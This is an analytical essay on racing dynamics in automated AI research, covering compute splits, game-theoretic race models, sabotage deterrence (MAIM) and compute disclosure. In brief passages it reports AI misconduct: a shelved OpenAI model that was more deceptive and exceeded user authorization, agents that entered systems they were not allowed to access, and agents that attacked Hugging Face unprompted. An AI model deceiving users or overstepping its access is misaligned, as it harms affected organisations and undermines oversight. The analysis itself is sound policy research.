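All these lags are between models that people outside their developers can use, but leading developers have better ones in-house. Thezvi points out that OpenAI's data on pretraining loss show a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the company's next internal model.

If a leader uses each new model internally for two months before releasing it, a follower that is three months behind the released models is five months behind the leader's internal ones. At today's pace of progress, the two extra months raise the leader's advantage from a factor of 1.6 to 2.2. At ten times that pace, the advantage rises from a factor of about 100 to over 2,000. The follower may also hold back its best model, in which case only the difference between the two delays adds to the gap.

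Keeping a model internal prevents distillation, because followers can't collect outputs from a model they can't use. It also keeps them from seeing that the model's capabilities are possible. Departing employees and gossip can still spread ideas, but nobody has measured how well copying works without a released model to study.

Copying also takes time even when nothing is secret. Epoch AI notes that a follower that instantly understood a new model would still have to train its own, which might take three months. That delay is tolerable today, but if progress were ten times faster, the leader's software would improve 100-fold before the copy was ready. Copying could then keep the gap small only if the follower also trained its models faster. More efficient algorithms would help, but the follower would have to obtain those too. Present lags are therefore weak evidence that followers would keep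 up during an intelligence explosion.

### What a developer loses by neglecting its customers

A leader that keeps its best model to itself gives up revenue that could pay for later research compute, and so does a follower that takes chips away from serving customers. Cunningham and colleagues describe an economic feedback loop in which better models bring in more money and data, which the developer uses to build still better models.

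Anthropic shows how fast this can work. Its annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was reportedly approaching $45 billion by May. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's compute spending was expected to double in one quarter, from about $3 billion to $6 billion. xAI did the opposite of the follower in the example when it rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic. xAI had less than half as much compute as OpenAI at the end of 2025, and Colossus 1 held nearly half of xAI's total. xAI also planned to expand its other large site, Colossus 2, to about 1.4 million H100 equivalents, so it hasn't left the race. But it evidently thought the rent was worth more than the extra research it could have done with Colossus 1.

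Customers pay a lot for a lead of a few months. Tom's Hardware reports that closed providers took 96% of the money spent on models through OpenRouter, a marketplace for developers, between May and September 2025. Open models are cheap, so their share of usage is much larger than their share of revenue. In August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter were open.

Demand for the best models is also growing faster than demand for AI in general. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* reports that between April and November 2026, the average active business user's requests to the company's frontier models rose 3.5-fold, while their requests to all its models rose 1.4-fold. A developer that stopped offering its best model would lose the fastest-growing part of its business.

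A developer that lost users would also lose training data. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could pull ahead of open ones by training their models directly on user feedback. A company with few users can't do much of this, however good its research agents are.

Neglecting customers to do more research can backfire. Suppose a developer's compute is growing fourfold a year, and it raises the share used for research from 35% to 70%. This doubles its research compute at once but leaves less than half as much compute for customers. With less revenue, the developer can't buy new chips as quickly, and eventually it has less research compute than if it had kept the share at 35%.

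| Growth of total compute after the move | Months until research compute falls behind the old plan |
|---|---|
| 3 times a year | 29 |
| 2.5 times a year | 18 |
| 2 times a year | 12 |
| none | 6 |

The follower in the example needs ten months, so the move could be worthwhile in every case but the last. It looks much worse if r is below 1, because the developer then gets only a temporary jump in progress, followed by years of slower growth in compute. A company would therefore neglect its customers only if it was fairly confident that the race would be decided soon. Forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 could make a company that confident, even if they are wrong.

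The loss of revenue might take a while to have an effect, because developers arrange their data centers well in advance, but they would still have to keep paying for them. Cunningham and colleagues note that investors still finance most of the spending, based on what they expect AI to earn later. A developer could survive a long drop in revenue if its investors believed in the plan, but if they saw the departing customers as a sign of failure, it could run out of money before its agents had found anything.

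Google can shift compute to research more easily than companies that depend on selling AI, because it can rely on its advertising revenue. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and around half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Google could give its researchers many more chips by taking them from that business. Anthropic is one of its cloud customers, so if the contracts allowed Google to take back the chips Anthropic rents, Google would slow down a competitor while speeding up its own research.

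## Why companies race to automate research

A company can speed up its research by diverting chips from serving customers, which reduces revenue, or by skipping safety tests, which makes an accident more likely. Whether either is worthwhile depends on what its rivals do. Economists study such choices as *games* and look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only their own choice.

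### Caution in a race

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a game in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

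A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a safe AI and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team builds a safe AI, the first team gets 1 − e, where e is *enmity*. Teams don't care who wins when e = 0, but when e = 1 they consider another team's safe AI as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by a margin Δ (delta). The runner-up can overtake only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ, where s is the leader's, so overtaking is worth at most s − Δ. Staying behind is worth (1 − e) × s. The runner-up therefore stays behind if:

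s − Δ ≤ (1 − e) × s, or equivalently s ≤ Δ ÷ e

The leader chooses the highest safety level that doesn't tempt the runner-up to overtake. That level is Δ ÷ e if the leader's margin, Δ, is smaller than e, and 1 otherwise.

For example, suppose enmity is 0.8 and the two capabilities are 1.5 and 1.1. The margin is 0.4, so the leader's safety level is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. If the leader chose 0.7 instead, the runner-up could win with a safety level just under 0.3. Winning that way would be worth almost 0.3 to the runner-up, compared with 0.14 for staying behind, so it would overtake. The leader's extra caution would therefore raise the chance of disaster to just over 70%. With a margin of only 0.1, the leader's safety level would be 0.125 and the chance of disaster 87.5%.

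### When knowing more raises the danger

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the game for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that don't know even that. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams with an enmity of 1:

| Range of capability (µ) | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
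| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

Risk falls as µ rises because skipping precautions adds at most 1 to a team's score, which matters less when capabilities differ widely. Risk rises with knowledge because knowledge changes which teams skip precautions. Teams that know only their own capability skip them when they are weak, and a weak team wins only if its rivals are weak too. When capabilities are public, even a very strong leader skips precautions if it sees a rival close behind.

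This result depends on the assumptions. With an enmity of 0.5 and µ = 1, the chance of disaster is 56% if teams know only their own capability and 42% if they know everyone's. The game also leaves no room for luck, which Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add with this formula:

chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × lead in score))

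The number m measures how decisive a small lead is. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss, and at very high values the higher score always wins. In the main comparison, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m is above about 6. At m = 6, a team whose score is 0.1 higher wins 65% of the time. When m is lower, a leader that sees a close rival gains too little from cutting corners, while knowing that a rival is far behind still lets it cut fewer corners.

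If acceleration in AI research became self-sustaining, small leads would probably be more decisive, since a few months' head start could grow into an enormous advantage. Openness about capabilities could then become more dangerous.

In both of these games each team makes a single choice, but real companies can watch one another and respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyzes a game in which two firms can change speed at any time, and both risk disaster when AI capabilities get ahead of safety research. Each firm can keep to a safe pace as long as the other does. But a firm can cheat unnoticed for a while, because its new models stay hidden until it deploys them. If the safe pace is half of full speed and models stay hidden for six months, a firm that cheats can gain a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival notices.

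Whether it matters how long models stay hidden depends on the risk. If the risk is low, the firms race anyway. If it is high enough, they can keep to the safe pace however long models stay hidden. In between, restraint can last only if models are hidden briefly. *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation* (2026) similarly finds that better information makes peace more likely in contests where each side has to decide how long to persist.

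Openness can therefore frighten a leader by showing that a rival is close, but it also lets a company slow down on the condition that its rivals do, because it can see what they are doing. Faster detection doesn't always help, though. In another model by the same economists, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), it can tempt each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

### Progress behind closed doors

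A company's rivals can test its products the day they launch, but they can't test its research agents. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that the automation of AI research will happen almost entirely "behind closed doors", although every leading American developer has announced it as a goal. Each company therefore knows that its rivals are automating research but not how much progress they have made.

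The United States was in a similar position during its missile race with the Soviet Union. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that the US Air Force expected the Soviets to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, and Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning them out "like sausages". The United States rushed to build its own. In 1961, it learned that the Soviets had four missiles to its own 40.

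AI companies could make the same mistake. In the numerical example, a leader that was 0.4 ahead but feared its margin was only 0.1 would cut its safety level from 0.5 to 0.125. Companies also have reasons to exaggerate their progress, such as attracting investors and staff, and rivals can't easily tell when they do.

A company that wrongly thinks it is behind may be especially reckless. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were losing a simulated race were more likely to choose unsafe development. They also based their choices on what their opponent had just done. Executives have more at stake than these participants, so the evidence is only suggestive.

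Secrecy can also dampen a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues contrast Sputnik, which led the United States to speed up its own satellite program, with South Africa's nuclear program. South Africa secretly assembled six weapons by 1990, and its rivals didn't build their own because they didn't know how far behind they were. If OpenAI had kept its first reasoning model, o1, internal, other developers would have had less to react to.

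I think automated AI research is more like the missile race, because the companies have announced what they are trying to do. If they keep their progress secret, rivals have to guess how far they have got, but still know there is a reason to worry.

Greater confidence that superintelligence is achievable could also make companies hurry. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models competition between states and finds that such confidence encourages racing, while moderate doubt leaves more room for a pause. If companies reason the same way, evidence such as METR's report on Anthropic may encourage other developers to speed up, even though it also helps the public understand the risk.

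### A model of the compute split

In the games above, speed comes at the expense of safety. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) instead describes a race in which each company chooses what share of its compute goes to making its models more capable. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and the rest serves customers. The race runs from an Automated Coder to AI that surpasses top experts in every field. Companies that finish earlier are more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe caused by any of them ruins them all.

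| Three companies | Compute for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing for the prize | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Prize doesn't depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Racing companies go so fast because each accepts an extra month of delay only if it would reduce the total risk by at least about 8.3 percentage points. (Gan measures risk by adding up the monthly rates of catastrophe.) Under a common rule, a company would accept the delay for a reduction of 0.25 points, the monthly discount rate. A racing company requires more for two reasons. It counts only its own third of the danger, which triples the threshold to 0.75 points, and it would lose some of its chance at the prize by waiting, which adds another 7.5 points.

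Competition also intensifies as more companies join the race. In Gan's model, companies put 11% of their compute into capability research when two are racing and 50% when three are. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn) also finds that having more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. Above a critical market size, firms in that paper's model race to build artificial general intelligence even though reaching it has negative expected value.

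None of this is evidence that rivalry determines how real companies divide their compute. Gan assumed the 50% figure and set the strength of the contest to produce it. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. The model also gives companies no revenue from serving customers, so without a race they do almost no capability research. A real company with no rivals would still want a better product to sell.

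### What companies have done

Companies' stated goals fit the race account. According to Hyperdimensional, OpenAI planned for hundreds of thousands of automated research interns, followed by a fully automated workforce. OpenAI's internal use of agents, measured in agent-workdays per researcher, rose about elevenfold in 2026, and Chan and colleagues quote Google as saying it uses AI in almost all work that involves writing code. But companies would also use agents more if the agents had become more useful, so this growth is weak evidence of rivalry.

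OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra looks like evidence against a race. The company had planned to release the model in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, in October 2026, but announced on September 28 that it would not. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes went beyond what users had authorized. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar". Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* calls this a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

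The decision shows that OpenAI will give up a launch in some circumstances, but it is weaker evidence that the company would slow its research. Jain said the bar is particularly high for models that OpenAI releases to users, and a model kept from customers can still help the company's own staff. If OpenAI's researchers kept using it, the company lost sales but little research speed, and it may even have had more chips to spare. An agent that misreports its work is also a poor product, so a company that cared only about profit might have made the same choice. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

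A less publicized decision is better evidence of restraint. The week before, OpenAI had said it would temporarily stop training its top models on tasks that involve external tools, after its agents repeatedly got into systems they were not supposed to access. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* describes this as a pause in training some capable models while OpenAI strengthened its safeguards. Unlike canceling a launch, pausing training slows research. But OpenAI's earlier restrictions on Astra mostly moved chips to other models, and this pause may have done the same.

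Executives have also said they would like to slow down. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed, as Fudenberg and Koh recount. In September, Amodei proposed slowing the development of AI capabilities, and Hassabis, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk soon expressed support.

These statements are compatible with a race. In *Racing to Ruin*, firms keep developing regardless of their rivals when the risk is low, but when it is high, each would stop if the other did. The executives say they are in the high-risk situation. Their statements may not be sincere, though, because a company that intended to race would also have good reason to encourage others to slow down. Six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in late September, agreeing to safety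 controls and audits but not to any limit on speed.

### Motives other than rivalry

A company with no competitors would still have reasons to automate research. Agents that make its models cheaper to run would save it money, and better models could do work that customers would pay for.

Chan and colleagues expect companies to automate AI research before most other work, partly for the competitive advantage. They also point out that the work is mostly digital, often has clear measures of success, and is familiar to AI companies, which have plenty of data about it. Some researchers may want to find out whether it can be done, or hope that it will bring medical cures sooner.

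*Racing to Ruin* offers a way to separate these motives from rivalry by modeling when a monopolist would stop development. In the model, a monopolist continues as long as further development would raise its profits by a larger percentage than the risk of disaster it adds. Two competing firms always go at least that far. Rivalry causes only the development beyond that point, so evidence that companies take risks to automate research is not enough to show that they are racing.

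### Evidence that rivalry drives the compute split

The most useful evidence would be weekly records of how each company divides its compute. If rivalry matters, a company should move chips to research when it learns that a competitor has pulled ahead, even if its own agents haven't improved.

A competitor's product launch is a poor test of whether fear of falling behind makes a company move chips to research. The launch may also draw customers away and leave chips idle, so a company that used those chips for research might only be avoiding waste. Moving chips while its own customers were still waiting would be stronger evidence, because the company would be giving up revenue. News about internal progress, such as METR's report on Anthropic, is a better test, because rivals learn that they may be behind while their customers have no new product to switch to. Researchers would still have to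 exclude cases where a launch followed soon afterward.

Seeing how companies respond when a competitor verifiably slows down would also help show what motivates them. A company that was mainly afraid of losing would probably slow down too, while one that wanted to save money or satisfy its curiosity would probably carry on. OpenAI's training pause could have been a small test of this if other developers had published how they split their compute before and after it.

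Internal planning documents could show whether managers justified a change by pointing to a rival, to expected savings or to a scientific goal. The documents would be most convincing together with the compute records, because managers may mention rivals to win approval for projects they wanted anyway.

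## Rivalry between states and the risk of pre-emptive attack

A company that fears a rival's hidden research can speed up its own, but a government can also hack or bomb the rival's data centers. Strategists call an attack *pre-emptive* if it aims to stop an imminent threat and *preventive* if it aims to stop one that is still growing. The distinction is hard to apply to AI research because outsiders can't easily tell how close a project is to succeeding.

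### From a lead to an attack

States, like companies, can test a rival's released models but not the models it uses only for research, which may improve much faster than a government can respond. If progress were ten times as fast as today, a government that took three months to confirm its spies' report and agree on a response would then face a rival with software about 100 times as good as the report described. Chan and colleagues warn that an intelligence explosion could turn a modest military lead, for example in hacking, into a decisive one, and that this prospect could prompt rivals to attack first or threaten to.

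Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) add in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a rival's project is frightening even if it goes well, because the rival could use a superintelligent AI to dominate everyone else. If the rival loses control of the AI, the AI could endanger everyone.

Several things have to happen before such fears lead to an attack.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Automated research puts one state's AI far ahead | models of AI progress, which disagree |
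| The lead brings military dominance, even over a nuclear power | argument only |
| The rival's leaders find out in time and believe both of these things | assumption |
| They don't trust promises that the leader will use its advantage peacefully | assumption, plausible between hostile states |
| They think they can stop the project at an acceptable cost | disputed |

The second step is especially speculative. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that advanced AI might locate nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make missile defenses good enough to stop a retaliatory strike. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Lonergan (2025) treats their fear of preventive strikes as an example of hype about military AI.

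But leaders could attack even if the first two steps are false, as long as they believe them. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, examines what might tempt states to go to war over AI. According to the newsletter Import AI, a later version of the paper implies that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. This creates a dilemma for anyone who warns governments about an intelligence explosion, since the warning could make an attack more likely.

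States have considered attacks of this kind before. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. It never acted, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think that the threat of attack could make the race safer. They expect rivals to sabotage any state's bid for dominance through AI, and they think states that foresee this will hold back. They call the arrangement *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

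The clearest trigger in their account is an *intelligence recursion*, their term for fully autonomous AI research and development (RSI in the strict sense). In their example, a developer makes 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed.

A rival could respond in increasingly severe ways:

| Level | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | reading developers' internal messages, hacking their staff's phones |
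| Covert sabotage | stealing models, secretly degrading training runs, making chips fail more often |
| Overt sabotage | deleting code, cyberattacks on data centers or their power plants |
| Physical attack | strikes on data centers or power plants |
| Wider conflict | attacks on many data centers, threats to targets unrelated to AI |

Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. Training runs are unpredictable even when nobody interferes, so a developer might mistake covert sabotage for bad luck.

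The threat works only if each side's projects remain vulnerable. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar condition in 1972 by agreeing to limit missile defenses so that neither could hope to survive a nuclear war unharmed. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want states to agree not to fortify their data centers. They also think fortification would be impractical, because an underground data center could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one. They want states to put large data centers far from cities, explain in advance what would provoke them, and let rivals inspect their projects. The standoff would delay superintelligence while states worked out a safer way to develop it.

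### Whether the threat would deter anyone

In an influential 2025 reply, three RAND analysts, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, objected among other things that a state loses its AI program whether rivals sabotage it or the state gives it up voluntarily, so it may as well try for dominance. Suppose a state values dominance at ten times what it would lose if its project were sabotaged. It then gains on average by trying if its chance of escaping sabotage is more than 1 in 11. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) answers that rivals would keep escalating, so a state that tried and failed would lose more. If that loss were as large as the value of dominance, the state would need a better than even chance of escaping sabotage. The paper adds that the threat would still be useful against a state determined to race, because protecting its project would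 use up resources that could have gone to research.

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, restates several of the other objections. A state that finished before its rivals attacked could use its new AI to stop them, so the threat of sabotage might encourage it to hurry. An attacker would also have to hit hundreds of targets in the other country, which Mazarr thinks neither the United States nor China could do without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think AI development is much easier to disrupt. They point to lax security at most AI companies, data centers too large and hot to hide underground easily, and chip supply chains that a powerful state could block for months or years. Both sides could be right, since hacking one project is much easier than shutting down a country's AI industry. But if sabotage only delays a project, the attacker has to repeat it,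 and each new attack could start a wider conflict.

### No obvious moment to act

Mazarr also objects that there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. He expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps, and earlier in some fields than in others, so no single advance would let one country dominate the rest. Without a clear threshold, each side would anxiously watch the other for signs of danger, a situation the RAND analysts called a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror."

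Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an intelligence recursion is a usable threshold and that deterrence doesn't need a precise one. American generals, for example, have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has tested the threshold. States could also clarify their limits through talks or, if those failed, through mild sabotage.

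The comparison with cyberattacks is weak because a government can easily avoid attacking another country's power grid, but companies automate research gradually and for commercial reasons, so they might cross a vague line without any decision by their government. If METR's estimate for Anthropic is right, AI had already sped up the company's research a lot by October 2026, well before full automation. A rival that waited for full autonomy would therefore be too late to prevent much of the acceleration, but acting now would mean attacking a company whose research people still supervise.

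States might also have too little time to respond after the threshold is crossed. David Abecassis, another critic, argues that an intelligence recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years. The length of training runs supports the longer estimate, at least for the start of the recursion, but three months could still be too short for governments that disagree about what they are seeing. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that states could set an earlier threshold, which would give them more time but require better information about one another's research.

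### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

Mazarr argues that nuclear deterrence worked because neither side could win by striking first. Each had enough protected weapons to retaliate, so it could wait during a crisis. MAIM instead depends on striking first, and a state that waits may lose its chance.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference. They say the nuclear comparison was only a teaching aid and that the better parallel is American action against Iran's nuclear program. They also think critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. If states will consider sabotage anyway, agreed limits and inspections should make them less likely to attack by mistake. This is a good argument for limits and inspections, but it doesn't establish that states should also keep their data centers vulnerable.

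Mazarr takes almost the opposite view and wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and to disperse, hide and defend their data centers so that an attack would achieve little. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also puts resilience ahead of winning or slowing the race.

Well-protected data centers would give a rival less reason to attack during a crisis, but they would also make a secret bid for dominance harder to stop. Which danger is greater depends mostly on how suddenly progress would accelerate. If progress is as gradual as Mazarr expects, few such bids would succeed, and protection looks better. If a few months of research could be decisive, the case for leaving data centers vulnerable is stronger, although that is also when a rival would be most tempted into a mistaken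 attack.

### What outsiders can tell from a data center

All these proposals depend on what states can find out about one another's research. Satellites can locate a large data center, and its power use gives a rough idea of how many chips are running. But inference uses the same calculation whether it serves customers or runs research agents, so neither method shows which the chips are doing.

A large amount of research could start unseen. If OpenAI had raised research agents' share of its compute from 4% to 64% at the end of 2025, the agents would have gained about a million H100 equivalents. OpenAI would not have needed a new building, and its power use might hardly have changed.

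A state could also mistake a rival's ordinary business for a surge in AI research. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, AI Frontiers, 2025) gives the example of China buying large numbers of chips for a national cloud service. American officials might sabotage the project because they thought China was racing to superintelligence.

Combining several clues would help, but not necessarily enough. Suppose analysts watch for a developer that tightens its customers' usage limits while its data centers stay busy. Suppose also that a research surge is under way 5% of the time, and that this sign appears in 90% of surges but also in 20% of ordinary periods, when demand is high. When the sign appears, the chance of a surge is:

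0.05 × 0.9 ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 19%

About four out of five alarms would be false. A government might act anyway if it thought missing a real surge would be more than about four times as bad as attacking by mistake. Arnold fears that each side would reason this way and know that the other did too. Each might then attack because it expected the other to attack first.

Research is also harder to target when a large share of compute goes to internal inference, because a developer can spread its agents over many data centers, including ones that serve customers, more easily than it can spread a final training run. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that transparency would spare data centers that only run consumer services, but an attack on agents in a shared data center would also cut off customers. An attacker could instead sabotage the training of the next model, though this would slow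 research less if developers learned to make large improvements without long training runs.

But research agents may make covert sabotage easier. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, point out that these agents have access to a developer's most sensitive code, data and models. A spy who compromised an agent could subtly influence the models it helps to build.

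Spies could also find out how a developer divides its compute, which developers don't systematically report. But Arnold notes that the same access would let them steal research, and a developer that discovered the spies might not believe they were only checking for a surge. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could inspect a data center and report only whether it was following the rules, though they call the idea speculative.

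### What officials have said

Chinese officials have begun to discuss these dangers publicly. In November 2026, 青原 wrote in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints (*如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, 2026). The essay describes an intelligence explosion in which AI might develop unintended goals and even threaten human survival. The journal's website repeated the passage eleven days later (Qiushi, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战*, 2026).

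*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the China analyst Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. But the Chinese term for "intelligence explosion" can also mean, more loosely, a "burst" of intelligence, and the essay may express the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. The essay doesn't call for slower development. It criticizes unnamed countries for export controls and recommends that states build trust by first cooperating on less sensitive matters, such as disaster relief and public health.

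Other officials have had different priorities. Rediff's *Why China Is Pushing For International AI Governance* (2026) reports that in September the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called for stronger safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control." Two days earlier, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay that put social stability first and cyber threats second and did not mention extinction. Thorbecke reports in *AI armageddon looks different from China* that Chen also opposed letting one country monopolize AI, which she interprets as a criticism of the United States.

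That objection to monopoly is closer to the fear behind MAIM than a general warning about losing control is. But none of these statements includes a threat of sabotage, and a government planning sabotage would have little reason to say so. Mazarr writes that, by most accounts, Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and don't expect a sudden strategic defeat. If China's leaders agree, they have less reason to strike first.

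The two governments are also talking. On November 20, the day after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Donald Trump said they had agreed to "joint guardrails" for AI. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that people should stay involved in military decisions. China's account of the meeting adds little detail.

### War games

War games can give some idea of how people might respond to a rival's breakthrough. In a RAND exercise, participants considered a Chinese moonshot program to develop *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most tasks, and an American company's request for government support. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that participants often favored investing in AI companies and relaxing energy regulations, which would speed up the race. They also had to judge whether the technical claims behind China's timeline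 and the company's request were true. Participants don't face the consequences of their choices, so this is weak evidence of what a real government would do.

The think tank CNAS (2026) has recommended an exercise on pre-emption that would test when and how the United States might intervene to stop China's development of advanced AI.

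## Proposals to disclose or limit research compute

As milder alternatives to sabotage, governments could require AI developers to report how much compute their research agents use, or limit that amount by law. Developers could also limit it voluntarily. Such a measure would make the race more stable only if it changed how chips are used, rivals could verify the change, and companies and states would accept the drawbacks.

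### Reporting how developers use their chips

Developers choose what to publish about their research agents, and even OpenAI, which publishes the most, could stop at any time. Sarma and colleagues found that no leading developer systematically reports how many of its improvements came from AI-generated ideas.

Chan and colleagues want policymakers to consider requiring companies to send standard reports to governments and outside auditors. To estimate r, for example, officials would need to know how each company divides its research spending among people, experiments and agents. To notice an acceleration early, they would need to know what share of research contributions comes from AI and how fast algorithms are becoming more efficient. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic are co-authors, so the idea has some support inside the companies that would have to report.

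Existing laws don't require developers to report these numbers. Chan and colleagues, citing Kwon and Casper's *Internal deployment gaps in AI regulation* (2026) among other work, say that current reporting rules either cover internal research poorly or don't specify what to measure. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would go a little further. According to *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues), it would require developers to explain publicly how they consider risk assessments before using a model internally. They would also have to send the Department of Commerce confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but none of these duties would reveal the compute split.

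Developers already track their chips, so reporting how they divide them between research and customers would take little work, but they would worry about leaks. Confidential reports would reduce that risk and still let a government spot a sudden move of chips from customers to research. However, they wouldn't reassure rival companies or foreign states that can't read them. Publishing the figures could make a leader hurry if they showed a competitor close behind, as in some of the race models. A reasonable compromise might be for each developer to disclose every quarter only whether agents used more than a tenth of its compute. Rivals would then learn of a large surge but little about how to copy it.

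### The dispute over METR's redactions

Anthropic faced a similar choice over what to redact from METR's report. In a post that ETV Bharat reproduces, Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, arguing that publishing a roadmap for going faster would worsen the risks METR is worried about. He also called the information commercially sensitive, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

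As thezvi objects, the missing evidence includes the analysis of bottlenecks, which matters for forecasts. The missing evidence also bears on Anthropic's own promises. METR's Ajeya Cotra thinks the company has already crossed its safety policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration", and outsiders can't tell whether she is right.

Anthropic's own reporting is a good reason to want outside checks. METR compared the risk report Anthropic published in August with a private version and other internal data. It concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration of AI development, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

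McCandlish's argument is strongest for specific techniques. Fist and colleagues think that publishing the industry's general technical trends would change little, because most leading companies in the United States and China already understand them, but that some breakthroughs should stay secret. By that standard, Anthropic could probably disclose how fast its experiment compute has grown without describing any discovery. That would help test Tadepalli's suggestion that extra experiments caused part of the acceleration. Anthropic could also show the full report to a second outside group, which could check METR's judgment without revealing anything to rivals.

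### Anthropic's delays

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI development should slow down, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, Hugging Face, without anyone asking them to. He thought an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for safety research. He proposed that each company first let outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's, that companies in democracies then agree on limits, and that their governments seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step.

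In November, Amodei again rejected a full pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. But Anthropic has delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to make future models more capable, and paused the general release of new frontier models. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times) reports that the pretraining delay helped Anthropic move staff to security work, and that the company found and fixed over 18,000 security issues.

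Amodei also wants Congress to require every leading developer to wait longer, for 60 to 90 days. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimate how much these measures would achieve.

| Measure | What arrives later | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
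| 14-day wait | Superhuman AI Researcher | about 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | TED-AI | about 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-to-90-day wait | Superhuman AI Researcher | about 2 months | Lifland |
| 60-to-90-day wait | TED-AI | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

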